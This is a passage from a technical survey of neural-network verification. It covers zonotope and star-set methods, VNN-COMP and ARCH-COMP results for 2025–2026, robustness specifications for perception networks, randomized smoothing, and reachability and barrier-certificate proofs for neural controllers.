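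ReLU(x) = 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂.

Subtracting x/2 removes e₁ and leaves y = 0.25 + 0.25e₂, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. The zonotope gives the exact range here because its lower line happens to have the best slope. PyRAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, both use zonotopes.

A star set is similar, but its variables must also satisfy a list of linear constraints. The verifier can therefore split a set exactly at a ReLU, adding the constraint x ≥ 0 to one part and x ≤ 0 to the other, or keep one set and use the triangle relaxation. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries coarse star sets, and uses finer ones only if the coarse ones fail. When an exact analysis finds a violation, NNV can construct the complete set of inputs that cause it.

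### How the tools compare

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July. Its main ("regular") track had 24 benchmarks, each a group of related problems, with 3,373 problems in all. An "extended" track had six more benchmarks, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and whoever proposed a benchmark chose a time limit for each of its problems. If one tool reported a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers ran the network on the proposed counterexample to decide between them.

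For each benchmark, the organisers add up each tool's points for correct and wrong verdicts, then rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

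Vibecheck was a new verifier that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines most of the methods above, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes and branch and bound. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

An entry called SuperSimple shows how much branching contributes. It looks for counterexamples by gradient descent and then tries CROWN and optimised slopes, but it never splits a problem. Excluding one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which supplied more than half of all counterexamples, SuperSimple found 345 counterexamples compared with α,β-CROWN's 520, but only 383 proofs compared with 1,564. These totals somewhat exaggerate the difference in proofs because the designers of several benchmarks had removed problems that plain CROWN could prove.

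The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks and used the same scoring rules. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. In both years the leading tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs.

The following table gives the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved on seven benchmarks, either by proof or by counterexample. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues. Some benchmarks use new random problems each year, so small changes mean little.

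| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% | 95.2% |
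| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision transformer benchmark, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with counterexamples, so the competition could hardly have exposed a wrong proof there. ACT also solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and received ten penalties for incorrect results on other benchmarks.

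NNV had a similar result, reporting proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. In a 2025 recount, the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples, and 19 of those proofs counted as wrong.

### What "verified" means at each size

The table shows no steady decline with size, because the difficulty of a query depends not only on the number of parameters but also on how many inputs can vary, how far they can vary, how many ReLUs this leaves undecided, and what other operations the network contains. A proof about a large network can also cover much less than a proof about a small one.

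A proof for ACAS Xu, which has 13,000 parameters, covers whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so it holds for every flight situation within them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to produce such a proof.

The two vision transformers in the competition have only about 70,000 parameters because the benchmark's designers cut them down to make verification feasible. One has two layers and the other has three, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. A transformer computes how strongly each part of its input should influence every other part, and it is difficult to verify because it multiplies computed values by each other. A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier fixes whether it is on or off, but a product of two varying values stays nonlinear however often the verifier splits its range.

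Each of these problems concerns one 32 by 32 pixel image in which every colour value may change by up to 1/255 of the full range. For ordinary digital images, this is one brightness level up or down. The set P contains as many as 3³⁰⁷² such images, or more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, all of which look the same to a person. A proof shows that the network gives them all the same label.

Kaulen trained six larger image classifiers in a way that makes proofs easier, and Ladner and colleagues report the results. One correctly classified 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the images were classified correctly and kept their label under any change of up to 2/255 per colour value. It reached no verdict on another 6.6% within 1,000 seconds. For a network of the same design that Kaulen trained for changes of up to 8/255, the proved share was 35.5%,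 and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 57.2%.

Benchmarks closer to driving and robotics have similar limits. α,β-CROWN solved 99% of the problems in one of them in 2026, but that benchmark covers only tiny movements of an indoor robot's camera, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The traffic-sign benchmark covers small changes to photographs of German road signs. All 36 problems that α,β-CROWN solved in it in 2026 ended in a counterexample, and no tool proved any sign safe in either year. Because finding a counterexample counts as solving a problem, a high share of solved problems can mean that the network is unreliable.

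VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. Only 18 problems use it, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them in 2026. Some of these properties allow a change to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values. A change to one pixel affects only a small patch of nodes at first, so most of the ReLUs stay active or stay inactive, and the verifier has little to approximate. Such a proof doesn't show that verification works in general for networks of this size.

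The networks that generate images of a car ahead have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. Each problem is to determine whether a second network recovers roughly the right distance from the generated image, over only a narrow range of distances and scenes. But a small change in the five inputs can alter many pixels in a realistic way, so these problems are closer to what a driving system needs than problems in which each pixel changes independently.

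The VNN-COMP organisers cite robots that run on vision-language-action models as a reason why verification matters, on the competition's site. These networks take camera images and written instructions and produce robot movements. A perception network with a billion parameters would be about 7 times the size of VGG-16 and about 14,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers. The small transformers are the more relevant comparison because vision-language-action models are usually transformers too. α,β-CROWN left almost four in ten of the competition's vision transformer problems unsolved.

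## Proving properties of perception networks over sets of images

Most of the competition's image classification problems concern local robustness, which requires a network to give the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε. The requirement does not refer to what the photograph shows, so a wrong label can also be robust. If a network classifies a photograph of a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, a verifier may be able to prove that it gives the same wrong label to every image within ε of that photograph. Mitra and colleagues point out that tools for analysing networks cannot prove a claim that relates an output to the true state of the world, because the true state is not an input of the network.

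Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and on which a verifier has also proved it robust. Ladner and colleagues report it for the six networks that Kaulen trained to be easier to verify. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the more accurate of two networks labelled 41.9% of 10,000 test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN certified 28.4% of the images for changes of up to 1/255 per colour value, and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 4.0%.

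A low certified accuracy can also reflect the limits of the verifier. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, a wider version of Kaulen's network labelled more images correctly than the narrower one (85.4% against 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN certified fewer of them (60.3% against 66.0%). It also timed out on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the images that timed out were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one, so it is unclear which is more robust.

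If ε is too large, it can be impossible for a network to be both correct and robust. Suppose a photograph of a dark road and one of the same road with a pedestrian in a dark coat differ by at most 0.04 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The image halfway between them is within 0.02 of both. A network that labeled both photographs correctly and was robust on both at ε = 0.02 would have to label the halfway image both "clear" and "pedestrian", so no such network can exist.

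No tool has proved a single sign safe in the traffic sign benchmark, which uses only nine photographs of German signs, three for each of three networks. Each network has to withstand changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness levels. The networks are unusual in that nearly all their weights are +1 or −1, and their activation function jumps between values instead of changing gradually like a ReLU. The most accurate of them still labels 96.5% of German test signs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 81.5% on Chinese signs of the same types, a drop that no proof about small changes to a German photograph would have revealed.

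*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that any method that uses labelled examples as its specification has this limitation, whatever its algorithm. It proposes instead recording which nodes are typically active for images of a class, and requiring that every input with this activation pattern receive the class's label. This allowed proofs over much broader regions, but an engineer still has to test whether a new photograph of a pedestrian produces the pattern.

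*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network as part of the specification. In its example, one network controls a car and another recognises stop signs, and the specification requires that, for every image, the first network brakes whenever the second detects a sign. The paper advises training the two networks on different data so that they don't share systematic errors. If both networks overlook signs covered in snow, the proof still holds even though the car doesn't stop at those signs.

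### Boxes around objects

An object detector outputs a list of candidates, each with a class, a confidence score and the four coordinates of a box. The usual measure of whether a box is in the right place is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = overlap / (area of predicted box + area of true box − overlap).

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They required the IoU to stay above a threshold, 0.5 in their experiments, for every altered version of an image. An ordinary verifier first computes a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates, and a second step uses these ranges to compute a lower bound on the IoU.

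Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10, and the predicted box matches it on three sides but has its left edge anywhere from 0 to 4 units inside the true one. In the worst case the predicted box is 6 by 10, so the IoU is 0.6. Plain interval arithmetic puts both the predicted area and the overlap between 60 and 100. The denominator could then be as large as 100 + 100 − 60 = 140, which gives a lower bound of 60/140, or 0.43. That is too low to prove the requirement. The bound is loose because it combines the largest possible box with the smallest possible overlap, which can't occur together because both depend on the same edge.

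Cohen and colleagues avoid this by noting that moving an edge of the predicted box towards the true edge never lowers the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 combinations to check. If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the lower bound is 0.

The method gave better results than interval arithmetic on 40 synthetic images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport, each 256 by 256 pixels. The network's layer sizes imply about 17 million parameters. The largest noise allowed was 0.002 per colour value, which is half a brightness level if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

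This network always outputs exactly one box, so it can misplace the runway but cannot leave it out or report a second one. For a detector with many candidates, a proof against missed and invented objects would have to establish two conditions for every image in the set:

- No missed objects: for every real object, at least one candidate has the right class, a confidence above the detection threshold, and a sufficient IoU with the object.
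- No invented objects: every candidate with a confidence above the threshold has a sufficient IoU with a real object of its class.

A specification needs to rule out both missed and invented objects, because a detector can avoid missing objects by covering the image with boxes of every size, and can avoid inventing them by reporting nothing. To rule out a missed object, a verifier may only have to find one candidate box that qualifies in every image in the set. To rule out invented objects on an empty road, it has to show that every candidate's confidence stays below the threshold in all of the images. Most detectors also discard boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, and a proof about the final list has to cover that step.

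The competition's YOLO benchmark tests part of the first condition. YOLO is a widely used family of detectors, and the benchmark uses a version whose main part was replaced with a much smaller network to make verification feasible. This simplified detector takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in all. Each problem requires that at least one box still detect the same object with enough confidence when the pixels change within fixed limits. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 problems, most of them in a little over two seconds, and reached no verdict on the other six. The requirement doesn't limit additional boxes, so a network could pass every problem and still detect a second, nonexistent object in each image.

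In *Combining Deep Learning and Verification for Precise Object Instance Detection*, Ancha, Nan and Held (2019) used a series of tests to reject detections of objects that are not there. They proved that, under certain assumptions, no false detection passes all the tests. The proof does not apply to their working system, which only approximates the tests, but the detections the system accepts are very likely to be correct.

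### A label for every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to each pixel. Local robustness is a separate requirement for each pixel, and the verifier reports which pixels keep their class under all allowed changes. For each pixel, it must bound the difference between the right class's score and every other class's score. Cityscapes, a standard set of street photographs, has about two million pixels per image and 19 classes, so verifying one photograph requires almost 38 million bounds.

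The share of certified pixels can be misleading. A distant pedestrian who measures 20 by 50 pixels occupies only 0.05% of a two-megapixel photograph. If a verifier certifies 99.9% of the pixels, the remaining 2,000 could include the whole pedestrian. But the network may not get all 2,000 wrong in any single altered image, because each pixel may fail under a different change.

According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), formal methods either do not scale to networks that segment high-resolution images or give bounds too loose to be useful. The paper adds that even in the leading verification competitions, the segmentation networks all have fewer than a million parameters.

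Hashemi and Sasaki (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, settled for a statistical guarantee. They used a form of conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability for new data of the same kind, here the network's outputs on randomly altered images. The method only needs to run the network, so it works with any architecture. Hashemi and Sasaki applied it to large networks that segment medical images and street scenes, including those in the Cityscapes dataset, and obtained tighter bounds than earlier statistical methods. The guarantee covers most random changes to an image but not the worst one, so it may be enough for sensor noise but not for an attacker who searches for a change that makes the network miss a pedestrian.

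### Distances and poses

A network that estimates distance must keep its numerical error within a limit, so the verifier only has to bound one output from above and below. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved that the estimate stayed within the permitted range in 8 of the competition's 21 problems about generated images of a car ahead. It found counterexamples in 12 and left one unresolved.

Many systems estimate a pose (position and orientation) in two stages. A network first locates keypoints, such as the corners of a runway, and a geometric calculation then derives the pose from them. Engineers usually set an error limit on the pose, such as 1 metre for position, but the verifier checks the keypoints. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, 2024) calculates how far the keypoints can move before the pose error exceeds this limit. The method then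 recasts the network as a classifier so that existing verifiers can check whether the keypoints stay within those bounds.

Separate limits for each keypoint can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a car is 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres away, and appears 60 pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The estimated distance is 1,800 divided by the apparent width. To keep the overestimate below 2 metres, the width must stay above 56.25 pixels, so it may shrink by 3.75 pixels. With separate limits, each side of the car may move inwards by half of that, or just under 1.9 pixels. If a change to the image moves both sides 3 pixels to the right, the left side breaks its limit even though the width and the distance estimate are unchanged.

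*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) therefore verifies all keypoints jointly. In the car example, a joint requirement would limit only the difference between the two positions. The paper also describes work by Yang and Pavone on three-dimensional point clouds that goes in the opposite direction, from uncertainty in the keypoints to a worst-case bound on the pose error.

### Changes described by a few numbers

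When a cloud covers the sun, thousands of pixels change together, by far more than the ε in most proofs. An engineer can describe such a change with a few parameters and put the calculation that alters the photograph in front of the network. The verifier then treats the two as one network whose inputs are the parameters. For brightness b and contrast c, the added calculation is

xᵢ = c x⁰ᵢ + b at every pixel i.

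This is an ordinary linear layer with two inputs, so the verifier can split their ranges as it does for ACAS Xu. The resulting set is also much smaller than the set for independent changes, which would have to include every noise pattern as strong as the brightness shift. In the runway experiments, Cohen and colleagues tested brightness shifts of up to 0.02, ten times their limit for noise.

Blur has two parameters, spread and intensity. *veriFIRE* (2026) applied this approach to an industrial system that detects wildfires. The study proved that the detector's output stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of the two parameters in a given range, which amounts to a proof against missed fires under those conditions. It also verified that the output responds monotonically to the strength of the fire's signal. If the output never falls as the signal grows, a proof for the faintest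 fire of interest also covers every stronger one that is otherwise the same.

A single angle describes a rotation, but each pixel's brightness depends on that angle in a complicated way, because the rotated image takes its values from between the pixels of the original. A verifier can divide the range of angles into small intervals and enclose each pixel's brightness between two straight lines within each interval. Alternatively, a trained network can produce the altered images. One of the competition's benchmarks uses this method for shear, which slants an image sideways, to test whether a classifier still recognises handwritten digits. The combined networks have between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 problems, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8.

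To model an occlusion, the verifier lets the covered pixels take any value and keeps the rest fixed. A 5-by-5-pixel patch has 784 possible positions in a 32-by-32-pixel image, and each position is a separate query with 75 varying colour values. If the patch has a known colour, only its position and perhaps its opacity vary. The CCTSDB benchmark uses detectors with about 100,000 parameters and varies only two inputs. Four tools solved all 39 of its problems in 2026, proving 11 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 28. The organisers had no description of the benchmark when they published the results, so it is unclear what the 11 proofs guarantee.

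The effect of camera motion also depends on the shape of the scene, since nearby objects shift more than distant ones. The indoor robot benchmark, MetaRoom, uses a dense three-dimensional scan to calculate what the camera would see as it moves along one axis or turns about another. Its networks have 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters and classify 32-by-56-pixel images into 20 classes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 problems and found counterexamples to 6. However, the benchmark gives the verifier only the range of values that each pixel takes during the motion, and lets all 5,376 colour values vary independently within their ranges. This loses the advantage of describing the motion with a single parameter, which may be one reason why the movements are so small.

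Luo's input set is the convex hull of several altered photographs, which contains every weighted average of them. An added linear layer computes the average from the weights, which are the only inputs. For changes in brightness, the averages are realistic images. When an object moves, the average of two photographs shows it faintly in both places. The real image of the object halfway between them may lie outside the hull, and the proof would then not cover it.

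### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the analysis of the network's layers altogether. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and outputs the label that gets the most votes. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ at every pixel. If the winning label has a probability p of more than one half, the vote cannot change for any image within the distance

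R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. The distance here is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

The worst case for this formula is a flat boundary between the winning label and all others. If the image lies a distance R from the boundary, a noisy copy of it gets the winning label with probability p = Φ(R/σ). Moving the image by R can put it on the boundary, where the vote is evenly split. No other arrangement of the labels with the same p lets a shorter move overturn the vote.

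With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a 32 by 32 image, this is a change of 2.7 brightness levels per value. For the 150,528 values of VGG-16's images, it is less than half a level. Smoothing works for networks of any size, but its guarantee against changes to every pixel weakens as images get larger.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 0.95. Unlike Hashemi and Sasaki's method, smoothing covers every change within the radius. The only remaining uncertainty is in the estimate of p.

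SegCertify applies smoothing to segmentation, with a separate vote for each pixel. At 99.9% confidence per pixel, a photograph with two million pixels could have about 2,000 false certificates. Requiring 99.9% confidence for all pixels together limits the chance of any false certificate to 0.1%, and only lowers the largest radius that can be certified with 1,000 noisy copies from 0.62 to 0.51.

For a distance estimate, the median of the outputs replaces the vote. If at least 84.2% of noisy copies give an estimate below 32 metres, the median stays below 32 metres for every change of size σ or less. The braking car needs this kind of limit on overestimates. But the guarantee applies only to the median of many runs, so the car would have to compute the median while driving. With 1,000 copies of each image and 20 images a second, it would have to run the network 20,000 times a second. The developers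 would also have to train the network to work on noisy images, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

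## Proving that a neural controller keeps a system safe

Even with perfect perception, the braking car would hit the obstacle if its controller braked too late. To look for such faults, engineers can leave out the camera and give the controller the true state, so that only two components remain:

next state = plant(state, controller(state))

Researchers have two main ways to prove that a control loop is safe. They can compute which states the system can reach at each step and check that none of them is unsafe. Or they can look for a certificate, a function of the state whose values show that the system can never enter an unsafe state.

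### Reachable sets, one step at a time

Suppose the braking car starts 30 to 30.6 metres from the obstacle at 20 to 20.3 m/s, which is one cell of the grid that Cai and colleagues used. The verifier first uses the methods for single networks to bound the controller's output over the whole cell. If the braking command lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the car decelerates at 4.69 to 5.77 m/s². The plant equations then give a distance of 28.99 to 29.60 metres and a speed of 19.71 to 20.07 m/s after one step. The verifier uses these ranges as the input to the next step and repeats the calculation for up to 238 steps, checking each time that the smallest distance is above zero.

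Many specifications also include a goal. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires the computed set of states to avoid the unsafe states at every step and to lie entirely inside the goal at some step.

In the car example, the range of speeds grew from 0.3 to 0.35 m/s in a single step. It may really have shrunk, if the controller brakes harder at higher speeds. A system with one variable shows what went wrong:

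next x = x + 0.1u, with u = −x and x between −1 and 1.

The controller pushes x towards zero, so each step multiplies x by 0.9. The true set has a radius of 0.9 after one step and 0.35 after ten. A verifier that bounds the controller and the plant separately uses only the fact that x and u each lie between −1 and 1, so it must include the case where x = 1 and u = 1, which the controller never produces. The computed radius is then 1.1 after one step, 1.21 after two and 2.59 after ten. If every state with |x| of at least 1.2 is unsafe, the verifier cannot prove safety at the second step, even though x actually moves closer to zero at every step.

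Enclosing the set of possible states in a box can also introduce error. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If a system turns its states by 45 degrees at each step, the true set returns to its starting position after eight steps, but a verifier that draws a new box each time ends up with one 16 times as wide as the original. This growth is called the wrapping effect. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), errors of this type compounded rapidly when researchers simply connected an analysis of the network to an analysis of the plant.

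### Keeping the sets tight

The most direct remedy is to preserve the dependence of u on x, as linear relaxation does. If the verifier proves that u is always within 0.05 of −x, then the next x is within 0.005 of 0.9x. After ten steps the radius is 0.38, close to the true 0.35, and with more steps it levels off at 0.05.

Akinwande and colleagues distinguish concrete reachability, which reduces the set of reachable states to a box after every step, from symbolic reachability, which keeps expressions in terms of the starting state across several steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction with mixed-integer programs. Symbolic analysis is tighter but needs more computation, because 50 steps of a three-layer controller amount to a 150-layer network with the plant equations in between. CLIPPER, the algorithm in *Closing the Loop*, therefore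 starts with boxes and uses symbolic analysis only for the steps where a check fails.

Most plants also have nonlinear equations. The motion of a pendulum, for example, depends on the sine of its angle. A Taylor model replaces such a function with a polynomial plus a small interval that bounds the remainder. For angles θ of up to 0.5 radians, sin θ is within 0.0003 of θ − θ³/6, so only this remainder is no longer tracked as a function of the starting state. Time can also be a variable in the polynomial, which matters because a real plant keeps moving between control updates, and a car could pass through an unsafe state before the next one.

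Polynomial zonotopes serve a similar purpose. An ordinary zonotope only adds up its variables, so its shape always has flat sides and no dents. A polynomial zonotope can also multiply them. With x = e₁ and y = e₁², it describes a curved line exactly, whereas an ordinary zonotope would have to include some of the area around the curve.

Splitting works here as it does for single networks. Splitting the example's starting interval at zero lowers the radius after one step from 1.1 to 1.0, even if the verifier still treats x and u as independent. With 20 pieces, the radius is 0.91. But halving every range of a system with 12 state variables gives 4,096 pieces. CLIPPER can also split the set partway through a run, at the step where the looseness arises. With a limit of 96 pieces, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set did. *Hierarchical End-to-End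 Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) reduces the number of pieces by also bounding the controller's curvature, and it needed substantially fewer on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with six state variables.

Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on problems from a 2025 competition on verifying closed-loop systems, after converting the problems to discrete time steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved five. On a simple model of a car that steers towards a goal, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, while two earlier tools based on mixed-integer programming took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CORA was probably faster because of the wrapping effect, since CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes and the car's motion rotates them.

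### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The verifier can also start from the unsafe states and compute which states lead to them. In the example, x can reach 1.2 in one step only from 1.33 or more, and in two steps only from 1.48 or more. These sets move away from the starting interval, so no number of steps leads from it to an unsafe state. For the braking car, this method would map every starting distance and speed from which a crash is possible. Bak and Tran searched the ACAS Xu loop this way.

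A network cannot simply run in reverse, because many inputs can lead to the same action. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this problem by using sets of pairs, each containing a starting state and a state the system reaches from it. The sets are hybrid zonotopes, which include binary variables and can therefore represent both positions of a ReLU exactly. Their size grows with the number of undecided ReLUs over all steps, so the method limits how many it represents exactly and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest.

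### What the tools can prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, the competition for closed loops, is part of a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. The organisers do not rank the tools. The table lists the time each tool needed for a proof. "Unresolved" means the tool tried but reached no verdict, and a dash means it reported no result.

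| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Car steering to a goal | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | Unresolved | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, normal training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | Unresolved |
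| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | Unresolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unresolved | – | – | Unresolved |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, in 33 seconds but could not verify the docking spacecraft, which has four. Its simulations of the spacecraft looked stable, but the reachable set "explodes over time". The specification limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear requirement. The limit also leaves very little margin, since a spacecraft that starts 70 metres away along each axis may move at up to 0.403 m/s and the starting set includes speeds of up to 0.396 m/s there.

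The two navigation controllers have the same task and the same size, two hidden layers of 64 nodes. Training updated the robust controller's weights using whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the normally trained one, which required splitting the starting set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the normal controller and 25 for the robust one. The training method can therefore affect how hard a controller is to verify more than the choice of tool does.

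The starting sets are small. In the car problem, the position can vary by 0.05 along each axis, the heading by 0.01 radians and the speed by 0.01. Covering a square with sides of length 10, with every heading and speeds from 0 to 2, would require about five billion such sets, which would take one computer more than 1,200 years at CORA's eight seconds each. The quadrotor's position and velocity can each vary by 0.8 along every axis, but it must start perfectly level and without any rotation. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor's specification only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of those six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded after each side of the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its original length, which leaves under 3% of the volume.

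The proofs also cover short time spans. The cruise control proof covers the five seconds after the car ahead begins to slow down, with the cars initially 79 to 100 metres apart. The longest proof in the competition covers 20 seconds, for a cart on a spring. No controller has more than a thousand nodes or more than five hidden layers. The tools also made little progress over the year. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compared five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. The four that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same problems, though JuliaReach became much faster on several.

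Some verdicts depend on modelling choices unrelated to the network. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and under that model the same controller fails. In an aircraft collision avoidance problem, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed fixed rules for that choice. An aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second stays safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always picks the one that brings it closer to the intruder. The conversion to discrete time also matters, since CORA verified the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP but not in the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues tested.

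### Certificates: Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate avoids following the system through time. A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target state, much as friction brings a ball in a bowl to rest by draining its energy. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system with discrete steps:

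V = 0 at the target and V > 0 everywhere else

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(state), for some κ between 0 and 1.

In the one-variable example, V(x) = x² works. Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and V by 0.81, so κ is 0.19. Because V shrinks by 19% at every step, x approaches zero.

The conditions usually hold only in a limited region around the target. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, but the system can leave a box near a corner even while V falls. Li and colleagues therefore certify only the part of the box where V is below some level ρ. For every state in the box, the verifier has to show either that V is at least ρ, or that V falls by the required share and the next state is still in the box. A system that starts in this part of the box then stays there and moves towards the target. The certified set lies inside the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which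 the system moves towards the target.

Bounded disturbances weaken the conclusion. If a gust can add as much as 0.02 to x at every step, |x| is certain to shrink only while it is above 0.2, so the proof can only show that x settles into a band of about ±0.2. Even without disturbances, verifiers often exclude a small area around the target, because V is so close to zero there that slightly loose bounds make the proof fail.

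For safety alone, the system need not settle anywhere. A barrier function h separates the states it can reach from the unsafe ones:

h ≥ 0 at every starting state and h < 0 at every unsafe state

if h(state) ≥ 0, then h(next state) ≥ 0.

In the example, h(x) = 1 − x² meets all three requirements. It is at least 0 on the starting interval and at most −0.44 on the unsafe states, and after one step its value is 1 − 0.81x², which is never negative while |x| is at most 1. This proves safety for unlimited time, and no error accumulates because the proof examines only a single step.

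In continuous time, the condition concerns the rate at which h changes. It may fall, but only at a rate of at most αh for some positive α, so it has to slow down as it approaches zero. For the braking car, a natural choice is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance under full braking:

h = d − v²/(2 × 7.93).

At 30 metres and 20 m/s, h is 4.8, the metres left over after the car stops. At 10 metres it is −15.2. Under full braking h stays constant, because the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. This makes h a control barrier function, which shows that *some* available action keeps the system safe, but not that the neural controller takes that action. To prove that, an engineer must put the controller's own output into the condition, or add a component that overrides unsafe commands.

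### Training a certificate and checking it

Finding the function is the hard part. Older methods search among polynomials and generally require the plant equations to be polynomials too, which rules out many systems. Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as V or h, often together with the controller. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual loop. A training program adjusts the network until the conditions hold on a sample of states. A verifier then either proves that they hold for all states or returns a counterexample, which goes into the training data for the next round.

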